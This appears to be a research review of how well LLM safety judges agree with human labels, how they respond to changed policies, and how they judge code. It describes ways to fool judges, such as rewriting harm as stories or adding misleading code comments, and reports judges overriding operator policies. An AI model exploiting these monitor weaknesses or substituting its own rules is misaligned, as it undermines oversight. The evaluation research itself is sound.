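Taking a majority vote among several judges can remove individual errors if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each judge is instead right 55% of the time, the majority is right only 57% of the time.

Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges often made the same mistakes. Judges that were right on 51% to 59% of all responses were right only 17% to 30% of the time when every other judge was wrong. If their errors had been independent, each judge's accuracy would have been about the same in both cases.

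They also measured how far the judges agreed on each response, using a score based on entropy:

concordance = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that flag the response. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. For several requests, average concordance was close to 1 even though the verdicts were mostly wrong. Averaging the judges' scores did not help much, since the averages for Llama 3.1 8B's responses had no clear correlation with the human ratings. The filter probably contributed to these results, because similar judges are likely to flag the same harmless responses that StrongREJECT flags.

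A vote among judges can agree closely with people on other samples. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority verdict of several large chat models matched human labels about 94% of the time, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each language. The judges were told to count refusals and incoherent answers as safe, which settles many of the difficult cases that attack methods create. The result supports using the vote on similar responses. It is weaker evidence that voting helped, since a single judge might have done as well.

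Biskupski and Kleber found that asking a model to review its own verdict, which is cheaper than adding other models, made nearly every judge they tried slightly or substantially worse. The F1 score of GPT-4o, their best judge, fell by 0.01, and the largest losses were among small models.

### Writing style

Eiras and colleagues changed only the form of the responses, whereas in the coin-flip study the content changed too. They took the 100 responses on which they had tested four trained judges and had another model rewrite them as bullet points, formal news or stories. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases. A valid judge should therefore have given almost all the responses the same verdict after the rewrite as before.

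The bullet points made little difference and slightly improved accuracy. The stories had a much larger effect on some judges.

| Judge | Harmful cases missed: original | As stories | Harmless cases flagged: original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

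WildGuard missed more harm but raised fewer false alarms, so its accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%. A tester who looked only at accuracy would not notice that it had become more lenient.

The effect on harm rates is larger. Based on these error rates, the HarmBench judge flagged 55 of the 100 original responses as harmful and 39 of the 100 stories, although half of each set was harmful. Llama Guard 3 flagged 54 original responses and 58 stories. The gap between the two judges' harm rates therefore grew from one percentage point to 19. A model that tends to answer in narrative form could look safer than another model under the HarmBench judge and slightly more dangerous under Llama Guard 3. Each error rate comes from only 50 responses, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the number of harmful responses the HarmBench judge missed tripled from six to 18.

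### Different judges on the same responses

Gao kept the responses fixed and changed the judge. Three people had labelled each of the 596 responses in HarmBench's validation set, and Gao used the majority label, which was "harmful" for about 45% of them. The last column below is calculated from Gao's precision and recall figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
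| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The reported harm rate would range from 3% to 53% depending on the judge. The trained classifier's rate is too high because of its false alarms. The three general chat models have high precision, but their rates are too low because they miss harmful responses, more than 80% of them in two cases. In a separate adversarial test, Gao found that changes that left the harmful content in place could reverse verdicts from all four judges.

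Gao recommends trained classifiers over chat models, but the test conditions favoured the classifier. Gao tested it on its own validation set, while the chat models applied a short rubric that Gao had not tuned. All three chat models were small and from 2024. Gao also compressed the models to run on one graphics card and cut each response to its first 512 tokens, or word pieces. The compressed classifier gave the same verdict as the original on 98.7% of responses, but Gao did not run the same check on the chat models.

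Larger chat models did much better in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. The report used a HarmBench set of the same size, also with three human labels per response, and added the labels to make a score from 0 to 3. It measured error as the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, as a fraction of the whole scale. GPT-4.1, given one rubric with a short description of each score, had an error of 0.098, or about 0.3 points. The error was 0.146 for GPT-4o mini, the weakest of five commercial models, and 0.346 for Prometheus, an older open model trained specifically for grading.

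These results depended heavily on the instructions. When Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite the rubric to make it more detailed, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.436. A judge that scored every response zero would have a similar error if about 45% of the responses were harmful, as in Gao's set. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria also made all five models worse on this material. Checking GPT-4.1 with one rubric is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges with another.

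The human score and the judge's score also measure different things. A human score of 2 means that two of three people called the response harmful, while the judge's rubric defines 2 as moderate help with the request. If all three people call a moderately helpful answer harmful, the human score is 3 but the correct score under the judge's rubric is 2. The average error also combines misses with false alarms, so a tester cannot work out recall or specificity from it. It does show that large chat models can come close to human labels on ordinary HarmBench responses. RAND's comparison with non-expert human graders covered essays and biology questions, so it does not establish that the judges match non-experts on safety.

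### Studies that found close agreement

Biskupski and Kleber conclude that judges are a workable alternative to people for basic assessments of quality and security. GPT-4o, their best judge, reached an F1 score of 0.96 against human labels. Several open models with 32 billion or more parameters and the smaller Qwen2.5 14B also did well. Every judge they retained gave consistent verdicts at least 95% of the time over five runs.

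Their test was easier than that of Schwinn and colleagues in several ways. It had 534 items, of which 118 concerned factual accuracy or similarity in meaning. Harmful and harmless items were roughly balanced, all the exchanges were short and in English, and one person labeled every item. Only 34 items came from attempts to get around a model's safety training. On those items, many of the smaller judges returned a correctly formatted verdict only 74% to 85% of the time when asked to reason step by step. The F1 scores are therefore least informative about the kind of material that Schwinn and colleagues examined.

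Qwen2.5 7B performed very differently as a judge under different test conditions. Its average F1 score was at least 0.85 in Biskupski and Kleber's first round of tests, but its F1 score was 0.29 in Gao's study. Biskupski and Kleber wrote criteria for each type of harm and asked for an explanation with the verdict, while Gao asked for a single word. The studies also used different responses for it to judge, so the instructions may explain only part of the gap.

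Smaller checks in other languages also support the use of judges. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), native speakers and the judge applied the same written policy to responses in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Kappa between their safe and unsafe verdicts was 0.81 to 0.84. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's verdicts. Kappa between the person and the judge was 0.86 on whether the model had complied unsafely. The researchers had added extra unsafe responses to the sample, which tends to raise kappa, so agreement on the full set could be lower.

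### Why the results differ

The choice of sample probably explains much of the gap. Most studies that report close agreement include plain refusals and obviously harmful answers, which are easy to classify. The coin-flip study removed most of the easy harmless cases before labelling and measured accuracy on the rest. Its responses also came largely from altered requests, which can produce text unlike anything in a judge's training data. The much milder change in style that Eiras and colleagues tested still tripled one judge's misses.

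The policy a judge applies also matters. In *IndicSafeEval*, people and the judge followed the same rules, and in Gao's study the labels came from the benchmark the classifier was built for. Schwinn and colleagues wrote a new scale for their labellers, but the judges they used had their own definitions. Biskupski and Kleber found a similar problem when they gave trained classifiers custom criteria. The classifiers did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, and Llama Guard 3 was poor at recognising text that could damage a brand. However, Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5 7B on four of the six categories within Granite's intended use.

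The studies also used different judges. The strongest favourable results come from large chat models with a suitable prompt, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Schwinn and colleagues tested four specialised judges but no large general model that could have applied the labellers' scale, so their results do not establish how such a model would perform on the same responses. Their data are public, so other researchers could give a large chat model the five-level scale and measure how much of the gap remains.

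## Harm that depends on context or on the policy in force

A tester who gives a chat model a written scale for judging harm assumes that the model will apply that scale instead of a definition it learned in training, and that it will use any facts it receives about the case, such as who asked the question or what a slang word means. A model can do one of these things and fail to do the other.

"A glass of wine with dinner is fine" is ordinary advice for a healthy adult, but it could contribute to a relapse in someone recovering from alcohol dependence. The right verdict also depends on the policy. One operator may forbid only advice that endangers the user, while another, in a country that restricts alcohol, may forbid any encouragement to drink.

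| Who asked | Policy against dangerous advice | Policy against encouraging drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | Pass | Flag |
| Person recovering from alcohol dependence | Flag | Flag |

A judge that is told who asked but always applies the first policy gets three of the four cases right. So does a judge that applies both policies correctly but is not told who asked. Despite their equal accuracy, the first judge needs a better way of applying policies, and the second needs information about who asked.

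*Safe for Whom?* (2025) tests how information about the user affects a judge's scores. The judge, OpenAI's o3, scores each response twice on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a user whose profile it receives. The two prompts are otherwise almost identical, so a consistent gap between the scores should come from the profile.

### Understanding a request and applying a policy

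Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, divide a judge's task into two steps. The judge first works out what kind of harm a request mentions, if any, and how severe it is. It then applies the policy to reach a verdict:

verdict = g(h(x), s)

Here x is the request, s is the policy, h is the step that interprets the request and g is the step that applies the policy. For example, a remark that women have faced discrimination throughout history falls under "violence and hate" in the study's standard policy. The remark is neutral information, so its severity is low and the correct verdict is "safe".

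Each step has its own measure, which counts how often the verdict changes:

- Context-sensitivity is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the judge receives extra information about the request and the policy stays the same.
- Steerability is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the policy changes and everything else stays the same.

Neither measure shows whether the new verdict is correct, so Alloula and colleagues also compared verdicts with human labels. They tested 13 judges (ten general chat models and three trained safety classifiers) on three sets of material.

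| Set | Material |
|---|---|
| NovelPrompts | 194 English requests, 61 of them unsafe, with words or events from after July 2024 |
| MultilingualPrompts | 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, 310 of them unsafe |
| SORRY-Bench sample | 1,000 unsafe requests with models' responses |

### Facts that are new to the judge

Each request in NovelPrompts came with a short explanation of the new term. Adding this explanation to the judge's prompt raised the F1 score by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. The gain was 0.09 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. With the explanations, the older models Llama 3.1 70B and Command A performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A tester may therefore be able to keep a cheaper judge up to date by explaining new terms.

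Explanations did not consistently help the judges on MultilingualPrompts, although about half of its requests require local knowledge. The judges could probably already interpret most of the regional terms. They changed their verdicts about twice as often on NovelPrompts, and in both sets more often when a request contained words that are rare in web text. Explanations taken from unrelated requests did not notably reduce accuracy, so the judges were not simply reacting to longer prompts.

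A familiar word or phrase can also take on a new meaning. One request used "LeBron", the name of a basketball player, as a sexual euphemism, and judges changed their verdicts 38% of the time when they were told what it meant. Another asked about "learn Chinese", a taunt suggesting that a struggling player will end up in China. No judge changed its verdict on that request. This may have been correct, since the explanation does not obviously make the question harmful, and low sensitivity to context is a fault only when the added facts should change the verdict.

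Definitions of words may also be easier for judges to use than facts about a person. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which common safety judges, including Llama Guard, missed many harmful cases when safety depended on a user's profile. Such cases contain no unfamiliar words, but the judge has to recognise that ordinary advice is dangerous for a particular user.

### Policies that conflict with training

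To measure steerability, Alloula and colleagues first removed the policy from the prompt. Accuracy under the standard policy changed by no more than about 0.02, so the judges' default judgments of harm already matched that policy closely. High agreement with human labels under a conventional policy is therefore weak evidence that a judge is applying the policy in its prompt.

They then replaced the standard policy with three others:

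- Policy A makes any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe.
- Policy B makes any mention of a harmful topic unsafe, even neutral information. A question about where to find resources on self-harm would count.
- The ball-sports policy makes any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe.

On MultilingualPrompts, policies A and B required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 0.15. Under the ball-sports policy, however, most judges scored above 95% on 240 responses about sports and other subjects, so they could follow an unfamiliar definition that did not conflict with their training.

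Some judges had the same problem when they applied the ball-sports policy to harmful requests, all of which the policy defines as safe. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% of these wrong. A judge that makes these errors is not measuring harm as the tester defined it, although an operator might welcome its refusal to pass dangerous material under a badly written policy.

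Judges became more responsive to the policy when Alloula and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" and gave equivalent criteria that did not mention safety. Steerability under policies A and B more than doubled. The neutral prompt also specified, topic by topic, which content belonged in each category, so the labels may not explain the whole effect.

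Accuracy improved less consistently. The table gives some of the results for balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity.

| Material | Policy | "Safe" and "unsafe" | Categories 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | A | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Multilingual requests | B | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Multilingual requests with responses | A | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Multilingual requests with responses | B | 68.4% | 49.4% |
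| NovelPrompts requests with responses | B | 62.1% | 69.4% |

Neutral labels improved accuracy in eight of the study's ten comparisons, often by only two or three percentage points. In the worst case, they reduced it to about chance. Testers therefore need to check neutral labels on the actual policy before using them.

Judges that adapted well to policy A also tended to adapt well to policy B. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Steerability was not consistently related to accuracy or context-sensitivity, so a judge's score on a standard test poorly predicts how it will handle an unusual policy.

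Some developers build judges to work with different policies. *CourtGuard* (2026) argues that a judge without an explicit policy relies on norms fixed during training, and proposes a judge that can adopt a new policy without retraining. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a judge to choose from a library of policies. The judge reads a short description of each policy's scope, retrieves the full text of the one it chooses, and gives a verdict. Testers score the choice and the verdict separately, which helps them tell whether a mistake came from choosing the wrong policy or misapplying the right one.

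### Changes in wording and strictness

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, test whether a judge responds to a policy's meaning or to its wording. They use the term policy invariance for three requirements. Rewording a policy should not change verdicts, making it more lenient should change them only towards "safe", and any remaining instability should occur in ambiguous cases. They tested four small commercial models on records of AI agents' actions, and later added a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

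The equivalent rewrites changed sentence structure, substituted synonyms or moved exceptions. For example, one clause forbids sharing private information without verified authorisation. Its rewrite puts the exception first, permitting sharing with verified authorisation and forbidding it otherwise. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved six aspects of the meaning, including scope, exceptions and the threshold for harm. They accepted 97% of the rewrites at the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the rest.

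Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is identical, so Weng and colleagues subtract this rerun noise:

excess changes = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on an identical rerun

| Judge | Rerun noise | Excess changes, equivalent rewrites | Changes, strict to lenient | Share of changes on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% | 18% |
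| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

The second column of figures averages the three kinds of equivalent rewrite. The largest effect Weng and colleagues highlight is 9.1%, for DeepSeek V3.2 when they moved the exceptions, but their full results include an effect of 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash when they changed the sentence structure. The average effect for GPT-5.4 mini was too small to distinguish from zero.

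In one case, an agent republished material from a public health website, and the human labels marked its behaviour as safe. DeepSeek V3.2 judged it safe three times under the original policy. After the researchers replaced words in the policy with synonyms, DeepSeek flagged the behaviour and cited copyright, which had not affected its earlier verdicts.

Even irrelevant notes in the policy, such as a version number and review date, affected some verdicts. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, and 35 of the 43 changes across the four small judges were from safe to unsafe. These figures include rerun noise, but noise alone would be unlikely to change so many verdicts in the same direction.

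The strict and lenient policies covered the same risks with different thresholds. Under the strict policy, sharing a user's data is unsafe unless the user has explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient policy, it is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient or that sharing causes significant harm. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the small judges' verdicts, and 397 of the 398 changes went from unsafe to safe.

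### Clear cases and the Policy Invariance Score

One set of agent records has two human labels for each case, one under a strict rule and one under a lenient rule. Weng and colleagues treat a case as clear if the labels match and as ambiguous if they differ. For the four small judges, 18% to 43% of all verdict changes after a policy was rewritten as an equivalent one were on clear cases. The researchers consider this range an upper bound because moving an exception can alter a policy's emphasis. The range is about 15% to 34% without the rewrites that move an exception.

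These percentages are shares of the changes, not of all verdicts, and they include rerun noise. The excess changes on clear cases are better evidence that wording matters. For the four small judges, they ranged from 2.7% to 6.5% when both verdicts were readable, and all four were statistically significant.

GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess changes, which suggests that its verdicts did not depend on the wording of equivalent policies. Weng and colleagues still count the 31% of its changes that occurred on clear cases after equivalent rewrites as a remaining failure. Rerun noise could account for that figure. Three of the five kinds of rewrite in the analysis were equivalent, and about two-thirds of the cases with two labels were clear, so about 40% of the changes would have met both conditions if they had fallen at random. The judge changed only about 6% of its verdicts after a rewrite, so the 31%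 amounts to roughly 2% of all comparisons.

This affects the Policy Invariance Score, which combines the three requirements:

score = 1 − 5 × [0.4 × excess changes + 0.3 × (1 − share in the expected direction) + 0.3 × share on clear cases]

The score cannot fall below 0, and negative excess changes count as 0. For DeepSeek V3.2, the sum in brackets is 0.4 × 0.035 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.143, which gives a score of about 0.28. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.47. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on whether its unreadable replies count as changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.54, which the paper classes as "fragile". Its whole deduction comes from the share of changes on clear cases.

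The score also omits how many verdicts change when the policy becomes more lenient. A judge that changed one verdict in the expected direction would lose no points for ignoring the policy in every other case. The researchers chose the weights themselves and recommend reporting the components alongside the total. A judge's result depends on the policy tested. Of the four small judges, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewording the first policy and the most affected by rewording a second one.

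### Why judges seem both to follow and to ignore policies

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges do use the policy, whereas Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges largely rely on a built-in notion of harm. Their conclusions probably differ mainly because they changed the policy in different ways. Moving from a strict policy to a lenient one changes how much evidence a judge needs before it flags something that its training already associates with risk. Policy A instead requires a judge to pass material that it was trained to flag. The ball-sports results support this explanation, because most judges followed a strange policy when it did not contradict their training.

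Policy B is harder to explain this way because it also sets a stricter threshold. However, it classifies requests for neutral information and help as unsafe, and developers usually train models to treat these as safe. A threshold can therefore move far enough to conflict with training.

The two studies also gave their judges different instructions. Weng and colleagues' strict policy told the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and their lenient policy told it to lean towards "safe". A judge can respond to these instructions by becoming harsher or milder overall, without applying each clause. Policy A requires the judge to become harsher on some cases and milder on others. Weng and colleagues also asked for a short explanation with each verdict. Alloula and colleagues asked for only the verdict, which may have made their judges less responsive to the policy.

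A judge that changes its verdict in the expected direction between the strict and lenient rules can still be wrong. On clear cases, people gave the same label under both sets of rules, so a judge that changed its verdict was wrong under at least one of them. The table shows, based on the published percentages, how often each judge changed its verdict when the human labels differed and kept it when they matched.

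| Judge | Changed on 150 clear cases | Changed on 50 ambiguous cases | Followed the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 102 | 39 | 87 of 200 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88 | 35 | 97 of 200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 17 | 120 of 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 25 | 130 of 200 |
| A judge that never changes | 0 | 0 | 150 of 200 |

All four judges did worse by this count than a judge that ignored the policy change. The comparison is rough because the human labellers may have used somewhat different strict and lenient rules from those given to the judges. Still, it suggests that the judges responded more to the policy's general strictness than to what it required in each case. This is compatible with Alloula and colleagues' finding that judges miss many of the specific changes a new policy calls for. A more direct test would apply both kinds of policy change to the same cases with the same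 judges.

### Psychosis, companion chats and regulated advice

Some real safety policies conflict with normally good behaviour. Correcting a false belief is usually helpful, but arguing with a person who has delusions may lead them to look for more evidence for the delusions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians on seven yes-or-no criteria for replies to users with signs of psychosis. Under these criteria, endorsing a delusion is a fault, but so is challenging it or giving practical advice other than a referral to professional help.

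The researchers turned published case descriptions into 16 user messages and collected replies from four models. Two people applied the seven criteria to the 64 replies, agreed with a kappa of 0.80, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Kappa with the settled labels was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three judges reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

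Agreement depended heavily on the criterion. Gemini matched the human labels perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The majority vote had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or added to a delusion. A judge can find a referral in the text, but it must work out what the user believes and how the reply builds on it to recognise that the reply adds to a delusion.

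In one message, a user claimed to have the power to grant wishes and described hidden forces sending curses. Llama replied as if this were a fantasy scenario and suggested a protective barrier, which could encourage the person to withdraw from others or do something dangerous. The same reply could be harmless to someone writing a story. The study included no fiction writers or other users without psychosis, so it doesn't show whether the judges would distinguish the two situations. The human raters had no clinical training, and 16 messages are too few for precise results on each criterion.

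Judges can make the opposite mistake when harmless role-play looks dangerous. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) collected conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, that users had posted on Reddit. In one, the user and Replika role-played a group whose members attacked one another over a lost "sacrifice". A human annotator labelled it harmless, but some judges classed it as physical aggression.

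Twenty judges labeled 2,123 conversations with one of eight kinds of harm or "no harm". Their accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%. A small Qwen3 model flagged 3% of the harmless conversations, the lowest share, and Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90% (417 of 465), the highest. No judge reached 80% precision on manipulation, which depends on hidden intentions and emotional pressure. Most did much better on sexual content and substance abuse, which are usually explicit.

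Ren and colleagues included only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged, so the harmless ones were unusually likely to cause false alarms. The six models were also among the 20 judges. A single annotator produced the final labels and revised them after seeing the models' predictions, which may have raised the measured accuracy. The results are therefore good evidence that judges differ widely on difficult conversations, but the false-alarm rates do not apply to companion chats in general.

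Judges may apply different definitions of safety when the term is open to interpretation. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges whether each response was safe, helpful and culturally sensitive, and whether it included a refusal, an explanation and enough warnings. Three hundred responses concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as hiring, and another 56 answered requests involving violence, crime and similar subjects. The researchers also translated all the material from English into five languages.

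They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. On the safety of the advice and decisions, judges gave matching verdicts 74% to 79% of the time, depending on the language, but alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01, so they agreed no more often than expected by chance, given how often each verdict occurred. On violence and crime, alpha was 0.42 to 0.61. Many of those responses were refusals, which are easier to classify.

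Some of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the advice and decisions as unsafe. Its stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges passed many more of the same responses. Either position could be a reasonable policy.

Individual judges also gave different verdicts in different languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged the Hindi version of one response for lacking warnings but passed the English version, which also lacked them. Some of the inconsistency may come from machine translation. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which verdicts were right.

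More specific questions helped in some cases. For the advice and decisions, alpha between judges was 0.54 to 0.67 on whether a response explained itself, but only 0.13 to 0.19 on whether it gave enough warnings. Each judge has to decide what counts as "enough", whereas for the psychosis criterion on professional help, judges only check whether the reply suggests it.

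## Code and other structured text

Most of the harm in a piece of code comes from what it does when someone runs it. Comments, layout and most names have no effect on how a program runs, but they can suggest a different purpose from its real one. In this short Python script, the comment and the behaviour differ:

```python
# Delete files older than 30 days
for file in folder.iterdir():
    if age_in_days(file) < 30:
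        file.unlink()
```

The computer ignores the comment. The third line selects files less than 30 days old and the fourth deletes them, so the script removes a user's recent work and keeps the old files. Changing "<" to ">" would make the script match its comment. A judge that relied on the comment would give both versions the same verdict.

### Four questions about a piece of code

A single harm rate for code can combine four questions that often have different answers: whether the system refused, whether the request was malicious, whether the output would run, and whether running it would cause harm.

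| Request and response | Refused? | Malicious request? | Runs? | Harm if run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a clean-up script and gets the one above | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A user asks for a script to delete a colleague's files and gets one that only lists them | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same request produces a deletion script with a missing bracket | No | Yes | No | Not until someone fixes it |
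| The same request produces an apology followed by a working deletion script | In words only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A judge that checked only for refusals would mark the file-listing script as harmful and might pass the response that apologized but included a working script, while a judge that considered only the request would pass the faulty clean-up script.

In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) graded coding agents' responses to malicious requests in stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the agent had complied and then whether the files it produced were harmful in intent or function. Parsing tools checked the harmful files for syntax errors. Finally, a separate agent that could not edit the files tried to run the program in an isolated container. Each stage counted only the cases that had passed the earlier ones. The table gives averages across seven models for the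 tasks that began with no code and six models for the others.

| What the agent started with | Complied | Also harmful | Also free of syntax errors | Also ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| One unfinished file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| An unfinished project of several files | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

A tester could report an attack success rate of 71% or 4% for the single unfinished file, depending on whether the code had to run. The lower figure is weak evidence of safety because Saha and colleagues found that agents often failed to insert their code in the right place, a mistake that a more capable agent or a person could fix.

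The researchers compared the judge's verdicts on refusal and harm with their own labels for 100 outputs. They report complete agreement on tasks that started with existing code. On tasks that started without code, there were three disagreements about harm, and in each case one of the two labels was "unclear". They also checked 50 decisions about whether a program ran and found none wrong, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. The people who labelled the outputs had also designed the judge, so an independent check would be stronger evidence.

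The judge assessed harm by reading the files, and the final stage tested only whether the program finished without an error, so no stage observed harm taking place. A harmful program designed to keep running in the background could therefore fail the final stage. If the judge deemed a harmful program harmless, the later stages never examined it.

### Agreement about requests

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) examined only the requests, collecting 6,675 from eight sets that researchers use to test whether models refuse to write malicious code. Five judges labeled each request by whether it asked for working software or for information, and the majority label was used. All five agreed on 77% of requests. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.77.

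An earlier panel of five different models had already labelled 3,133 of the requests. Where both panels reached a majority, their labels matched 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.95. Young and Moody argue that the distinction must be real if a completely different set of judges reproduces it. The agreement shows that language models sort these requests consistently, but both panels used the same instructions and worked examples, and there were no human labels to compare theirs with. Some requests also begin with phrases such as "Generate a code", so judges could agree by responding to the wording.

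Kappa can mislead when nearly every case has the same label, as happened in one of the eight sets. The majority label was "software" for all 160 requests in the set, and pairs of judges agreed 85% of the time on average. But the judges chose "software" so often that chance agreement was about 86%, which made kappa slightly negative. Young and Moody recommend reporting raw agreement as well as kappa in such cases.

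Agreement among judges about what a request asks for does not show what the resulting code does. The judges saw no responses, and nobody ran any code. Five judges could read the clean-up script and all agree that it deletes old files because they relied on the same inaccurate comment. Running the script once on a folder of test files would reveal the mistake.

### Changes that leave the function intact

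In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a program's appearance affects judges. They chose 200 programming problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each. They removed the original comments, then made six changes that did not affect what the code did. Six judges, mostly models from 2024, read the problem and the code and decided whether the solution was correct.

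The table shows GPT-4o's results on the Java programs. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Change | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 63.3% | 74.9% |
| Comment declaring the code correct | 91.8% | 51.0% | 71.4% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 87.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 80.1% | 67.3% | 73.7% |
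| Comments describing the wrong task | 59.8% | 78.5% | 69.2% |
| Variables renamed with 24 random letters | 84.8% | 55.8% | 70.3% |
| An added function that the program never uses | 81.5% | 58.8% | 70.2% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs fell most, by 26.7 percentage points, when comments described the wrong task. These comments also made it reject more incorrect programs, so its average accuracy fell by only about 6 points. The comments mainly made the judge stricter, which still affects any rate based on its verdicts. GPT-4o accepted about 62% of the unchanged programs, 41% when comments described the wrong task and 70% when a comment declared the code correct, although half the programs were correct in each case.

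The other judges had similar weaknesses. On Python, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 49% of correct programs without comments and 83% with a comment labeling them correct. Its average accuracy rose because it had been rejecting too many correct programs. Larger models were not consistently more robust. The average effect was about the same in all five languages.

Moon and colleagues then asked one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write test cases for the Python programs before giving its verdict. This reduced the effect of comments describing the wrong task from 11 points to 3 on correct programs. A comment declaring the code correct still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 points, about as much as before. The judge's average accuracy on unchanged programs fell from 72% to 67%. Only the prompt changed, so the judge apparently had to predict the test results rather than run the code.

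The study measured whether judges recognise correct code, which is different from recognising harmful code, so a safety judge could be more or less sensitive to the same changes.

### Results from newer models

Newer studies have tested similar changes on more recent models, with mixed results. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used 32 programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow. They made a version of each that ran but got the physics wrong, for example by reversing a plus or minus sign. They then replaced the comments with ones from a simulation of a different process. Gemini 3.7 Flash handled the misleading comments well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even when it could run them.

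*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models on 100 code samples with different kinds of comments. Misleading comments had no significant effect on the most capable models, although a sample of this size could miss a small effect. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models had to predict a program's output. Rewriting the program without changing its meaning generally reduced their accuracy a little, but it reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy substantially.

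Information outside the code can have a larger effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether code was vulnerable, meaning it had a flaw an attacker could exploit. They kept the code fixed and changed one sentence in the prompt. In one comparison, the sentence described either the benefit of recognising safe code or the damage from missing a vulnerability. When the prompt mentioned the damage, GPT-5.2's flagging rate was about 21 percentage points higher for vulnerable C and C++ samples and about 22 points higher for harmless ones, so it flagged more code without getting better at telling the two apart.

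When Shahriar and colleagues varied how the prompt described the code's author, the models' precision in flagging vulnerable code stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. The samples were difficult and half of them were vulnerable, so flagging code at random would give a precision of 0.50, and the models were close to guessing.

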